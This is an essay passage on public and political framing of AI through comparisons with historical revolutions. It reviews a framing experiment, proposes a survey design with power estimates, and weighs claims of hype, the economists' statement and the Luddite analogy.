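People who worry about grand comparisons, such as likening AI to the origin of humans, often fear that these comparisons could make a problem like a biased hiring program seem hardly worth a politician's time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a related idea in three experiments, published in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits.

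Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. At least in a survey, then, people can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another.

The headlines were about a future disaster and didn't compare AI with any past event, so the result is only indirect evidence about historical comparisons. Survey respondents can also worry about everything at once, but a parliament has limited days to debate bills, so lawmakers could be distracted even if the public isn't. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that hearing AI compared with the origin of humans or the Industrial Revolution makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or jobs.

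### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies only the past event to which AI is compared. Such an experiment could show whether comparing AI with a larger event makes people expect a larger change. It would be less useful for explaining a change in their policy views, because the events differ in the lessons people draw from them as well as in size.

A better design would vary the event and the moral separately. Everyone would read the same short article about AI, ending in one of these four sentences:

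| | A sentence about hardship | A sentence about gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | AI will be as big as electricity, which put lamplighters out of work. | AI will be as big as electricity, which lit homes and kept food cold. |
| **Industrial Revolution** | AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution, which ruined the hand weavers. | AI will be as big as the Industrial Revolution, which made later generations far richer. |

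A fifth group would read the article with no comparison. If size matters, responses should differ between the two rows. If the moral matters more, the difference between the columns should be larger. Researchers would first need to test the sentences on other people, because ruined weavers may seem much worse off than unemployed lamplighters, and researchers could then mistake a difference in sadness for a difference in size.

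After participants read the article, researchers should ask them specific questions, such as how much richer or poorer they expect the average family to be in twenty years, and whether they would support compulsory safety tests that delay new AI systems by six months. The second question should mention the delay because nearly everyone will support safety tests that have no drawbacks. Researchers could also ask some participants, a week before they read the article, what they associate with the Industrial Revolution. This would show whether the comparison affects people with different associations in opposite ways. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

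Such a study would have to be fairly large. With 500 people reading each sentence, 1,000 would see each event and 1,000 each moral. If about half of them support the safety tests, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over six percentage points, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a three-point difference would take nearly 9,000 people across the four groups. An effect as large as the original one for beasts and viruses could be detected with about 125 people on each side of the comparison, so a small study could rule out very large effects.

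### Who gains from a grand comparison?

Companies that sell AI benefit if investors and customers believe it will be as big as the Industrial Revolution. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, compared AI with the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions at an OpenAI event and said it is advancing at unprecedented speed. Critics call such claims hype.

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, make the charge more carefully. They analysed 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expect catastrophe and five by critics of both, and three presented several views. Both the enthusiasts and those who expect catastrophe described AI as a break with everything before it. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this prepares people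 for urgent demands to speed AI up or to stop it. They argue that it also leaves little room for democratic debate about which AI to build and who should benefit, because citizens can only react to a change that is already on its way.

Part of their case is now weaker. They thought that commentators were overstating AI's progress because models struggled with problems unlike those in their training data, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Their political argument doesn't depend on that. Urgency can shut down debate even if AI is advancing quickly, which may be when people are most tempted to skip it. But urgency can also be justified. Korinek and his fellow organizers asked for research as well as new institutions, and one of them acknowledged uncertainty by comparing the present to driving in fog.

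One reply to the charge of hype is that people with nothing to sell make the same comparison. Hearing it from them is stronger evidence, because the head of an AI company, even a sincere one, would probably make it whether or not it were true. Suppose he would call AI as big as the Industrial Revolution with a probability of 90% if that were true and 75% if it weren't. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should then move only to about 55%. If an independent economist would make the claim 60% of the time when it is true but only 15% when it isn't, the same listener should move to 80%.

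It is debatable how independent the economists' statement is. Fortune (2026) noted that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Korinek himself was on leave at Anthropic. But the signatories also included Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who says the industry's current direction amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, and economists as far apart politically as Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. The list had nearly 2,000 names within days. A more serious limitation is that the signatories said only that AI "may" become radically more powerful and that this "could" cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. Someone who put the chance at 10% could honestly sign that, so the signatures show that many economists take the possibility seriously, not that they expect it.

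Grand comparisons can also harm the companies that make them, because people who keep being promised another Industrial Revolution may expect to lose out as the weavers did. The AI blog Interconnects agrees that AI is comparable in size to past industrial revolutions but argues that it has so far given most people few tangible benefits. The first two industrial revolutions eventually brought ordinary people cheaper clothes, sewing machines and indoor plumbing, whereas patients are unlikely to credit an AI company when their family doctor prescribes a new drug. The blog also cites "Engels' pause", the period from about 1790 to 1840 when the British economy grew but working-class wages stagnated. It says that if industry leaders think this is the closest parallel, people who aren't benefiting are right to push back.

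Some critics use the comparison without accepting that AI is a revolution. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) describes a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage to make workers less skilled and less secure. This analogy is about the relationship between bosses and workers, so it could be right even if AI turns out to be no more important than the microwave oven. To gain that leverage, a boss only has to convince workers that a machine could replace them, and claims about another Industrial Revolution may help.
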